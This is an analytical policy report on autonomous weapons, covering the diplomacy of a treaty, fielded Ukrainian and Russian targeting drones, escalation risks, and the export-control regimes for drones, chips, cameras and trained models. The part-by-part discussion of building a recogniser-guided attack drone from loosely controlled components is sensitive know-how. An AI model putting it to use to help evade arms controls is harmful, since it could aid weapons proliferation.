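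Autonomous weapons are a harder case than anti-personnel mines. By the 1990s many officers thought mines were worth little, whereas armies expect autonomous weapons to become more valuable. Hospitals were treating many people who had stepped on mines years after a war, but the victims of autonomous weapons are difficult to tell apart from those of other drones. Officials could also count and blow up a stockpile of mines, while a drone's hunting mode can be deleted and reinstalled the next day.

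Singapore's delegate argued in September that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. South Africa and South Korea want to keep the work in the CCW because a second forum could produce conflicting rules. These are reasonable objections to treating such a treaty as a solution. The treaty would not protect anyone from Russian weapons in Ukraine, and states that joined it and fight alongside the United States would need to know which joint operations they could still take part in.

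A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could still be useful. About 100 countries favour binding rules, and among them they buy weapons, make components, train officers and host factories. If they agreed not to acquire munitions that search for and attack people, manufacturers would have a smaller market and police forces in those countries could not legally use them. A treaty would also settle definitions that reluctant governments might later accept, as some governments outside the mine ban treaty came close to doing. The case for going outside the CCW will be stronger if the GGE produces nothing binding by 2028. Until then, a separate negotiation might give Russia and the United States an excuse to leave the Geneva talks.

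### Promises without a treaty

The United States has preferred voluntary commitments. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states promise, among other things, to conduct legal reviews, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, to test systems throughout their life cycles, and to be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. China, Russia and India have not joined.

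These promises are more specific than parts of the elements, largely because they did not need Russia's agreement. Unlike the Geneva text, they cover decision-support software as well as weapons. But the declaration bans nothing, has no inspectors and creates no legal duty, so a government that breaks it risks only embarrassment.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023, hosted by the Netherlands and South Korea. China and the United States both supported its first call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final declaration, and China and the United States did not sign.

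Voluntary texts are supposed to attract the powers that reject treaties, so this decline is a serious weakness. The decline suggests that the American government now objects to more than legal obligation, and that support for voluntary texts can change with an election. These texts are probably most useful among allies, who can compare test methods and refuse to share data with a partner that ignores its commitments. In September the United States itself proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to autonomous weapons. A government that took part could begin by publishing how often its reviewers had rejected a weapon or restricted its use.

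## How autonomous targeting spreads

Diplomats have given themselves two more years to write an instrument on autonomous weapons. Over roughly the past two years, Ukraine has gone from ordering 10,000 AI-guided drones to launching more than 10,000 in a single summer. Some drones in the war in Ukraine now find their own targets, though most probably still attack something a pilot has picked out.

### Steering and searching

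Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon to its target over the last stretch, often after the radio link is lost. A pilot marks a truck on the video feed, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a basic version on the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. This software follows whatever moves and stands out from its background, without recognising what the object is. It therefore cannot find a truck by itself or tell whether the truck is an ambulance.

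Paragraph 25 covers searching weapons because their operators specify only an area and a class of target. It does not cover a drone locked onto a target its operator chose. News reports call both "autonomous", and sometimes use the word for drones that only fly a preset route without a pilot. Published totals often combine all three types.

### Why armies want it and can get it

Jamming is the main reason for the demand for autonomy. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that a Slovak volunteer who flew small first-person-view (FPV) drones for Ukraine until early 2025 came home disillusioned because the drones, which pilots steer by video, lose their link easily. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation over the last stretch of the flight raised the success rate from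 about 10–20% to 70–80%.

If each drone succeeds 15% of the time, a unit needs 15 drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit. At 75%, it needs two. The guidance is worth buying unless it makes each drone about five times as expensive. These drone counts assume that drones fail independently. They don't when one jammer is stopping them all, so the real gain under heavy jamming could be larger.

The hit rates are uncertain. They come from a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. The study counted a drone as hitting its target if it landed within a "reasonable radius", and the rates don't measure whether the target was lawful. A pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly.

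Terminal guidance works only if the pilot can see the target before the link fails. CSIS put the average lock-on distance in combat at about one kilometre. If jamming cuts the video further out than that, the pilot never sees the target, and a drone sent after a mobile target has to find it on its own. Better jamming therefore moves the human decision earlier, closer to launch.

The parts for autonomous targeting are easy to buy. CSIS counted 705 components useful for AI in recovered Russian drones. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, and more than half came from American companies.

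Software spreads even more easily, because both countries adapt openly available models. According to CSIS, an enemy can copy drone hardware in weeks, while encryption makes software much slower to copy. However, not everyone encrypts their software. One Ukrainian interviewee told LB.ua in October that Ukraine learns of a new Russian system every two or three weeks, from drones it brings down or that fail to explode. Russia presumably learns from Ukrainian duds the same way. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov calls Russia's skill at copying and mass-producing military technology the main challenge, according to Adevărul's *Fostul ministru ucrainean al Apărării, Mihailo Fedorov, anunță o nouă inițiativă*.

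The war also supplies the labelled military images that researchers elsewhere lack. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will train targeting models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. Britain has signed a deal with Kyiv for battlefield data to develop drone swarms, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). Such footage mostly shows Russian equipment in Ukrainian fields, so models trained on it may do worse elsewhere.

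### What Ukraine has fielded

Ukraine began buying its 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In Breaking Defense, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to be AI-enhanced. No published data seem to show whether it met that goal. Axe dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for FPV drones and spring 2026 for medium-range drones.

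Even total production is uncertain. Charter97's *Украина задействует на передовой в два раза больше FPV-дронов, чем Россия* (2026), citing The Times, reports a defence ministry plan for seven million drones of all types in 2026. A serviceman quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) expected eight or nine million FPV drones alone. Neither figure shows how many can guide themselves.

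The clearest sign of a shift to searching weapons is the Hornet, an American-designed loitering munition with a range of more than 200 km. According to a defence source in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), Ukraine had launched over 10,000 in three months, and most strikes used AI guidance and targeting. A weapons expert at Janes, the defence publisher, said in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) that Ukraine can send hundreds towards a rough area and let the software direct them onto military targets as they find them. If these accounts are correct, Ukraine is regularly using autonomous weapons, in numbers that no government had acknowledged before. But the total comes from one unnamed source, who did not say how often an operator also watched or chose the target.

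Russian state media claim that the Hornet drone aims at civilian buses. A Russian drone designer interviewed in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Фещук, 2026) says only that its software could pick out a bus, and describes no particular attack. Any recognition software used to find vehicles on a supply road risks selecting a civilian bus. Nobody outside the war has published the Hornet's error rate.

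Humans have kept more of their role in air defence. In June Fedorov, then minister, described an interceptor that automates 95% of the work of destroying a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. An operator still chooses the Shahed and orders the strike, according to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*. Varenikova (2026), in The New York Times, counted dozens of AI-assisted interceptions since the previous November.

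According to Censor.NET, Fedorov has also said that Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea, and that it attacked fuel stores and military equipment without killing any civilians. Ukraine can do little to check whether civilians were killed, since its own people were not there to see who was near the fuel stores.

### What Russia has fielded

Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025 and roughly 400 Lancets, which are far more expensive, according to CSIS. All the mass-produced versions carried some basic AI, mostly to finish an attack that a pilot had begun. Ukrainian specialists doubted that even the Lancet's most publicised strikes on fast boats were autonomous in their final phase, because the flight path looked as if a person was steering.

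Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the V2U's first known combat use to February 2025. Those that Ukraine recovered that summer had a mobile-data modem, but those from October and November had no communication equipment. CSIS concludes that the V2U is "likely" fully autonomous. It also describes a group of seven that left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. That account rests largely on Ukrainian observation, which cannot establish why the drones changed course.

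Better evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, where a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station on 6 July 2026, struck a wall nearby and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that people chose the station and software chose the final target, probably propane tanks. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), The Insider's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports evidence including a small Nvidia computer, the absence of control antennas, and unencrypted code listing the kinds of object to attack.

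Missing antennas are weak evidence, because a drone on a preset route does not need them either, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The code is much stronger evidence, but investigators read it on drones that had failed to explode, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The conclusion about the drone that killed people is therefore partly inferred from similar drones. Bondar says that, if confirmed, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

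The main reports compare as follows.

| System | Who picks the object | Reported scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya-2, standard version | The pilot | About 2,200 launches in September 2025 | CSIS, from open sources and interviews |
| Russian drones with a trained recogniser | Software, near a place that people chose | Tests from May to July 2026 | Ukrainian investigators, with wreckage that reporters saw |
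| V2U | Software, probably | Unknown | Ukrainian intelligence and technical analysis |
| Hornet | Apparently software, within an area that people chose | Over 10,000 in three months | One unnamed defence source |
| Ukrainian interceptors | The operator, in the system Fedorov described | Dozens of AI-assisted hits by June 2026 | Ukrainian officials and The New York Times |

### The "Army of Robots"

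President Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July. On 26 September Fedorov announced an "Army of Robots", a private venture, not a Ukrainian government programme (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*). He wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months and an assault to succeed without infantry within twelve. The plans also include cheap interceptor missiles and AI-based strike systems, according to Mediafax's *Ucraina anunță un nou proiect militar* (2026).

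Fedorov, a politician, set these goals at a technology conference and illustrated them with an AI-generated video. The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches 'Army of Robots' initiative* reports that he did not name the organisation behind the project, and that people still have to occupy the ground after existing robot assaults. The video's narrator says that people control the machines from a safe distance, so a remote-controlled humanoid could meet the six-month goal. The money probably matters more than the humanoids for the spread of the technology, because Fedorov plans to invest in other companies, test their products with the army and scale up what works. Private firms can then look for foreign customers after the war.

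### What happened in Libya

Many articles date the first autonomous attack on people to Libya in 2020, based on a March 2021 report by the UN panel that monitors the arms embargo there. The panel said that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had hunted Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops with armed drones and with autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition. It wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

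That sentence describes what the weapon could do. The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 chose a target by itself in Libya, or that one killed anybody. Its sentence about the pursuit also covered remotely piloted drones, so it does not show which machine attacked whom. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the Kargu-2 cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. STM had an interest in saying so, but nobody has published flight logs or recovered software that contradict it. The Libyan case may have been an autonomous attack, but the evidence is much weaker than for Zaporizhzhia.

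### Armed groups and criminals

Armed groups have used drones for years. The Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Mexican cartels have since used similar methods. In these attacks a person watched the video and picked the target. The Houthis in Yemen have sent drones much further, often to coordinates fixed before launch, in which case the software doesn't select the target either.

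There seems to be no well-documented public case of an armed group or a gang using machine-learned software to select its targets. Such groups have long used cruder autonomous weapons, though, such as booby traps, which need no operator. In 2006 Hezbollah fired radar-guided missiles at an Israeli warship off Lebanon, and one reportedly hit a merchant ship instead.

Criminals have little reason to want a weapon that searches for targets, since they usually have a particular person in mind and few of their opponents can jam a drone well. An insurgent group facing a modern army has more reason. It would probably adopt terminal guidance first, because that makes up for a shortage of skilled pilots. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with such features in 30 minutes to a day. The ICRC's fear that armed groups will acquire autonomous weapons is therefore a reasonable forecast, but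 investigators have not yet documented this happening.

### Early limits or an arms race

Supporters of early limits want rules before armies come to depend on the weapons. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had deployed them widely, so few officers had to give up a weapon they already had. The chance to act that early has passed for munitions that seek out vehicles and may be passing for those that seek out people. Varenikova reports that some systems in Ukraine can already single out enemy soldiers.

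The spread of autonomous targeting also affects where a workable autonomy threshold can be set. A ban on striking without a radio link would cover vast numbers of cheap drones that two armies rely on, and neither would accept it. A rule requiring a person to pick the target would still allow terminal guidance, in which the drone follows an object its pilot has marked. But that rule would be harder to enforce, because a drone can gain the ability to pick targets quickly. Within a year, the Molniya seems to have gone from following objects its pilot marked to finding propane tanks by itself in tests.

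Opponents reply that Russia will ignore any such rule. LB.ua's interviewee said it is already impossible to stop the development of autonomy, and compared giving it up to the United States abandoning nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union built them. In a New York Times profile carried by Dnes.bg, Fedorov called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said they will protect the countries that own them.

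The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than they suggest. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, so a lead lasts, whereas Fedorov himself complains about how fast Russia copies. The nuclear powers also negotiated limits with enemies they did not trust. But the objection, like the fear of cheating, does count against a ban on weapons that an army badly needs.

This argument is much weaker against limits that barely reduce military effectiveness, such as a small search area, a record of each launch or a ban on hunting people in towns. An army can keep these limits whatever its enemy does. The same interviewee said that Ukraine shares the view that a person should make the final decision to strike. Reports about the Hornet are hard to reconcile with that, unless choosing an area counts as the final decision.

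Human control does not protect civilians from an army that wants to hit them. Russian FPV drone pilots, watching live video, attack civilians so often that people call the practice a "human safari", and a UN inquiry found it amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

### When the other side is also a machine

Fedorov expects autonomous drones to eventually fight other autonomous drones, according to Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*. This would hardly escalate the war in Ukraine, because it is already total along the front. The danger of escalation is greater between states that are not at war but patrol the same sea or border with armed machines.

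Suppose each attack provokes on average *r* automatic attacks in reply. If *r* is 0.9, one mistaken shot leads to about ten attacks in all and then the exchange dies out. If *r* is 1.1, the exchange tends to grow, and with replies every ten seconds there would be about 180 attacks before an officer who needs five minutes to understand what is happening could step in. A cap on attacks without new authorisation, of the kind Norway suggested in Geneva, would stop the exchange sooner, even if only one side had it.

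Something similar has happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share prices down by about 9% within minutes, and an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped end the fall. Two hostile navies have no shared institution that could impose a pause on both of them. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., RAND Corporation, 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, though one game with invented forces is weak evidence.

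Using machines can also make a crisis easier to contain. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That restraint depended on a person having time to decide. It would also be much harder after a fatal mistake, such as a munition searching for lorries drifting over a border and killing people. The neighbouring government would have to work out whether the strike was a malfunction or an attack, probably without access to the software. An expert cited in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone may go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or friendly forces.

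## What export controls can and cannot reach

Most countries that want autonomous weapons will buy them, or some of their parts, from abroad. Governments can use export controls to block these sales or attach conditions to them. These controls work best on equipment that is scarce and easy to recognise at a border. They work less well on a trained target recogniser, which is a small computer file that anyone who has it can copy.

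### From a list to a licence

An exporter first checks whether its product is on the government's control list. Cozen O'Connor's *Recent Updates To U.S. Export Control Regulations Further Ease UAV Restrictions* (2026) explains that each entry on the American list of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) has a number and one or more reasons for control, such as missile technology or anti-terrorism. Those reasons determine which destinations need a licence. The exporter must also consider the buyer and the intended use, because some unlisted goods need a licence if they are going to an army under embargo.

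Officials reviewing an application usually want a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what. They can forbid the buyer to pass the goods on without permission. According to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, American law also covers foreign-made military goods that contain more than a small share of certain controlled American parts. Officials sometimes visit the buyer after delivery, and companies that break the rules face fines or prosecution.

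The exporter normally classifies its own product. That works tolerably well for an engine, which will be the same engine in a year's time.

### What the lists measure

The most widely used lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Russia, Ukraine and most of Europe, but not China or Israel. It keeps one list of military goods and one of dual-use goods. Each member must write the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Changes to the lists need consensus, and Russia has reportedly blocked many of them since 2022.

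Wassenaar's dual-use entry covers drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for half an hour if they can also handle gusts of 25 knots. Its military list covers drones designed or modified for military use and military equipment for recognising targets. An arms company therefore already needs a licence almost everywhere to sell a loitering munition to a foreign army, and the licence is the same whether or not a pilot steers the munition all the way.

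The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which has 35 members, bases its export controls on range and payload. Members have agreed to a strong presumption of refusal for any missile or drone that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, and they consider drones with that range but a smaller payload case by case. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review exports of large drones as it reviews crewed aircraft, which the regime does not cover, so the presumption no longer applies to American sales of large armed drones such as the Reaper. Steptoe notes that the dual-use rules still contain the 300 km and 500 kg tests.

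The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) restricts drones largely by range and payload, which are poor guides to autonomy. The Hornet, which reportedly finds its own targets in Ukraine, has a range of more than 200 km, but the MTCR does not cover it unless its true range is at least 300 km. A cargo drone that can carry half a tonne of food 300 km gets the strictest treatment. The MTCR also covers some crop-spraying drones because they could spread chemical or biological agents.

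The United States has been loosening its export rules on civilian drones. Until January 2026, companies needed a licence to export drones that fly for 30 to 60 minutes anywhere except the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. An interim rule then added most Wassenaar members to the exempt countries (Mondaq, *BIS Updates Export Controls For Certain UAVs*, 2026). In August the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, raised the endurance at which national security controls begin from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped the test for gusts. Companies can now export drones below that limit to most destinations without a licence, which appears to make the American rule looser than Wassenaar's.

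When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased drone export controls, it kept restrictions on military buyers in a few countries, including China. It also kept stricter controls on drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment, regardless of flight time. Without those stricter controls, an adversary could buy a cheap drone just to remove an expensive sensor, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls*.

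These lists hardly mention autonomy. The US Munitions List, which covers weapons, comes closest with an entry for flight-control systems that let drones fly as a group without human input and, if armed, coordinate their targeting. Where dual-use lists mention autonomy, they mostly refer to autonomous flight, which many hobby drones have.

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation takes most of its list from the same international groups. It also lets authorities require a licence for unlisted goods in some cases, such as when they are meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Member states make their own licensing decisions on weapons exports, using common criteria.

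China belongs to neither group, but it makes so many of the world's drone parts that its rules may affect more drones than any other country's or group's. It controls exports of certain engines, infrared cameras, radars and radio equipment. Since 2024 it has also barred exporters from selling even unlisted civilian drones if they know the buyer wants them for military purposes. Zhang (2026) reported in *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US* that from 5 August China would apply strict case-by-case review to exports of listed drones, key components and related technology to the United States. That restriction depends on the destination rather than on what the drone can do.

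The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014 according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026), restricts transfers based on how the buyer is likely to use the arms. Article 6 forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed at civilians. Where Article 6 does not apply, Article 7 requires the state to assess the risk of serious violations and to refuse the transfer if that risk remains overriding after steps to reduce it.

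An exporter could use Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty to demand a munition's error rates in the terrain where the buyer would use it. But a wrongful engagement caused by a malfunction is not always a serious violation of international humanitarian law, so a high error rate might not be enough to refuse the export. The treaty does not expressly cover software, and it only encourages states to reconsider a licence when new information appears. The United States, Russia and Israel are not parties.

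### One small attack drone, part by part

A fully assembled quadcopter that flies for 20 minutes, carries a two-kilogram warhead and uses an onboard recogniser to find vehicles is a weapon, and exporting it requires a licence. A workshop could instead obtain a warhead locally and buy everything else separately. The table assumes that no arms embargo applies.

| Part | Does a control apply? | Could a government enforce it? |
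|---|---|---|
| Airframe, motors and propellers | Rarely, if they are ordinary civilian parts | Poorly: hobby suppliers sell them worldwide |
| Camera | Often for good thermal cameras, seldom for daylight ones | Fairly well for the best thermal cameras |
| Chip | Usually not: it is too weak for the rules on AI chips | Poorly |
| Trained model | Yes if made for a weapon, generally no if public | Poorly: the file is tiny |
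| Training data | Perhaps, if made for a weapon | Hardly at all for footage already online |
| Software update | As for the model, if it crosses a border | Poorly, unless the drone accepts only the supplier's updates |
| Technical help | Often, if it concerns a weapon | Fairly well against companies, poorly against volunteers |

The August rule relaxed controls on minor parts, even those designed for certain military drones. Steptoe lists propellers, chargers, brackets and carrying cases among them. The Bureau of Industry and Security believes such parts provide no significant military or intelligence capability, which seems right for any one part on its own.

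Thermal cameras are the best item to control. The main control lists exempt many models that take no more than nine frames a second. A drone flying at 30 metres a second travels more than three metres between frames at nine frames a second, but only one metre at 30. The slower camera is good enough for inspecting roofs but makes it harder to hit a moving truck. Inspectors can measure the frame rate, and relatively few factories make the sensors.

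Export controls on AI chips are aimed at those used in data centres. Under the American rules of October 2023, a chip's score is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The main entry starts at 1,600, and a drone computer that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 320.

Even when a rule covers a chip, someone has to track where the chip goes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls assume officials can verify use after the sale and detect diversion through other countries, but provide no way to do either. The United States has barred nearly all such electronics from Russia since 2022, yet investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage of the Russian drones that apparently choose their own targets.

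Governments have tried to control models too. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models, the numbers they learn in training, under export control for the first time, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The rule applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Suppose a small detector needs 10 billion operations to process a picture and three times as many to learn from it. Training it on 100,000 pictures, 300 times over, takes:

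3 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁵ × 300 ≈ 10¹⁸ operations

That is about one hundred-millionth of the limit, so the rule would not have covered a typical target recogniser. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025 but kept the legal powers behind it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. The company withdrew the models, then restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

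The Anthropic case shows how quickly a government can restrict a model that one company keeps on its own servers. But a recogniser with three million numbers, at two bytes each, takes up only six megabytes, about the size of two phone photographs. American and European controls also generally exempt published software. A workshop can download a public detector and retrain it on a few hundred pictures, much as the Dutch camouflage researchers trained theirs on 360.

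Lawyers could argue either way about whether labelled images made to train a weapon count as controlled technical data. Help from experienced engineers is easier to regulate, because American law treats helping foreigners to design or operate a weapon as a service that needs a licence, even if the helper uses only public information. This rule is easier to enforce against a company that sends engineers to a foreign test range, which leaves contracts, invoices and visa records, than against a volunteer on an encrypted call, who may leave no records.

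### Drones that become autonomous after delivery

Suppose a company sells an army 1,000 remotely operated drones whose software can follow a vehicle that the pilot has marked. The licence application describes them accurately. Six months later the army loads a new model, and the drones can now find vehicles by themselves, though their cameras, computers and steering software haven't changed.

If the supplier sends the model from abroad, that is a new export, and the supplier's government can require a licence. In the United States, whether one is needed depends on how officials classify the drone. The August rule removed national security controls from software for civilian drones that fly for less than three hours. But Steptoe reports that exporters should consider whether the stricter military entry applies to a drone if its maker has added even one feature for a military customer that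 it would not include for civilian purposes. A mode that hunts for rocket launchers clearly meets that test. A mode that finds vehicles of any kind may not, because rescue teams and traffic authorities could use it too. The army could then retrain the model on military vehicles at home.

If the buyer's own engineers write the update, nothing crosses a border. The exporting government can object only if the original licence restricted such changes, and it may not learn of them until someone examines a drone's wreckage. The "is capable of" test in the Geneva text also does not settle whether a drone that lacks only a six-megabyte file already counts as autonomous.

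Before a sale, licensing officers could at least ask whether the buyer can load models without the supplier's help and how much spare computing power the drone has. Being able to load models isn't proof of bad intent, since customers want to fix faults quickly, but officials should assess a drone that allows it as one the buyer can make autonomous.

### The transfer rule that Geneva dropped

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS made an exception to the rule against transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. States could keep or transfer the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures, but the draft required them to destroy those weapons afterwards.

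In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He suggested that the matter might come up again in negotiations on an instrument. The paragraph does not seem to have returned the next night. When he presented the adopted report a week later, he mentioned no transfer rule in his summary, and Austria complained that important paragraphs were missing.

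The rule would have restrained exporters less than its wording suggests. Almost any competently built munition can be used lawfully somewhere, such as against warships on the open sea, so a government could still have sold one to a buyer who meant to release it over a city. Armenia raised the more practical problem when it regretted that the draft did not address the risks of transferring such systems, including diversion to someone other than the approved buyer. The group could take up these risks before 2028.

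### Controls aimed at autonomy

A government could add autonomy to its control list, perhaps with an entry for software specially designed to let a weapon choose and attack a target that no operator has determined. The Wassenaar entry on drones is a precedent, since it also covers equipment for converting a crewed aircraft into an uncrewed one. Listing the software separately would extend controls to updates sent from abroad. It would also require exporters to disclose a hunting mode that they can now leave out of a technical description.

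A control-list entry for machine-learned targeting would add little for complete weapons, which already need a licence. It would mainly affect civilian drones with targeting software. A supplier could avoid an entry limited to software "specially designed" for targeting by calling its product a vehicle counter, while an entry covering any software "capable of" targeting could include much of the world's object-detection software. Russia could also veto adding the entry to the Wassenaar lists, though the United States and the EU can add controls of their own.

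*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governments should regulate military AI by its intended use and foreseeable effects, not by the hardware used to train it. That would cover a small recogniser built for a weapon, which every rule based on computing power misses. But customs officers cannot measure intended use the way they can measure a frame rate. Regulating by use depends on what exporters know, and careless exporters will try to know as little as possible.

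Licence conditions may do more. An exporter could require that an operator pick each target, that the buyer use the hunting mode only at sea, or that it report any change to the targeting model. Buyers have accepted similar terms. When the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023, Ukraine promised in writing not to use them in populated urban areas and to record where it used them. Buyers have the most reason to keep such promises when they need more deliveries, as Ukraine did. An army that has already received 50,000 cheap drones and can repair them itself has less reason to comply.

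Suppliers can back up a condition with a technical lock, so that the drone runs only software carrying the supplier's digital signature. A good lock would stop most soldiers from loading a model they had found online, but not an engineer who replaces the drone's computer. Replacing it is easy on a quadcopter built from hobby parts and much harder on a sealed munition. Small companies have sold ways to bypass the no-fly zones programmed into civilian drones from DJI, the largest Chinese drone maker.

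Buyers have good reason to resist locks, because whoever controls the signature can refuse an urgent update during a war. The American memorandum NSPM-11 already rules out arrangements that let a company disable AI the military depends on. A log is easier to accept. The ground station could record the software version, mode and search area at each launch, and the record would survive if the drone were destroyed, though the buyer would still have to hand it over.

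Agreements among suppliers are the weakest of these options once a product is on general sale. DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept buying its drones through resellers and using them in large numbers. A supplier has more control when customers use its model over the internet, because it can close their accounts. Closing an account doesn't disable a munition that must work under jamming, because the munition carries its own copy of the model.

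### What stricter controls would cost

A government that refuses a sale also gives up influence over the buyer, who may buy from another country instead. Chinese companies sold armed drones to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates after Washington turned those governments down. American officials then had no say in how the buyers used the drones.

Let *s* be the chance that a refused buyer gets a similar weapon elsewhere without conditions, *H* the civilian harm it would then do, and *C* the harm if the first exporter sells with conditions. Refusal leads to less harm on average if:

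*sH* < *C*

If conditions would prevent half the harm, refusal is better only when the chance of a rival sale is below 50%. If the buyer would ignore the conditions, *C* equals *H*, and refusal is better unless a rival sale is certain. Governments that defend a sale on the grounds that a rival would otherwise make it should therefore have to show that their conditions work. Even then, a party to the Arms Trade Treaty may not arm a government it knows will use the weapons to commit the crimes listed in Article 6.

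A broad export rule on recognition software would burden civilian users. A model that finds a truck under trees is useful to foresters and rescue teams, and a university might need a licence to let foreign students work on it. When the United States began easing its drone export rules in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that capabilities it once thought sensitive had become cheap and easy to buy, as Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026) reports. Ordinary object detection has also been cheap and easy to buy for years.

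*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) credits export controls with delaying China's advanced chips and slowing the spread of encryption. The chip example is more persuasive because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and each is about the size of a bus. Encryption was only a few pages of code, and when American law restricted its export in the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, shipped it abroad and scanned it back in. The US government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

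Public detectors, like PGP, are now too widely available for export controls to contain. Recognisers improved through months of combat are not, because their makers keep the models and much of the footage secret. Controls on these models and footage could delay a buyer with no combat data of its own, at least until someone recovers an unencrypted copy of a model from an unexploded drone.
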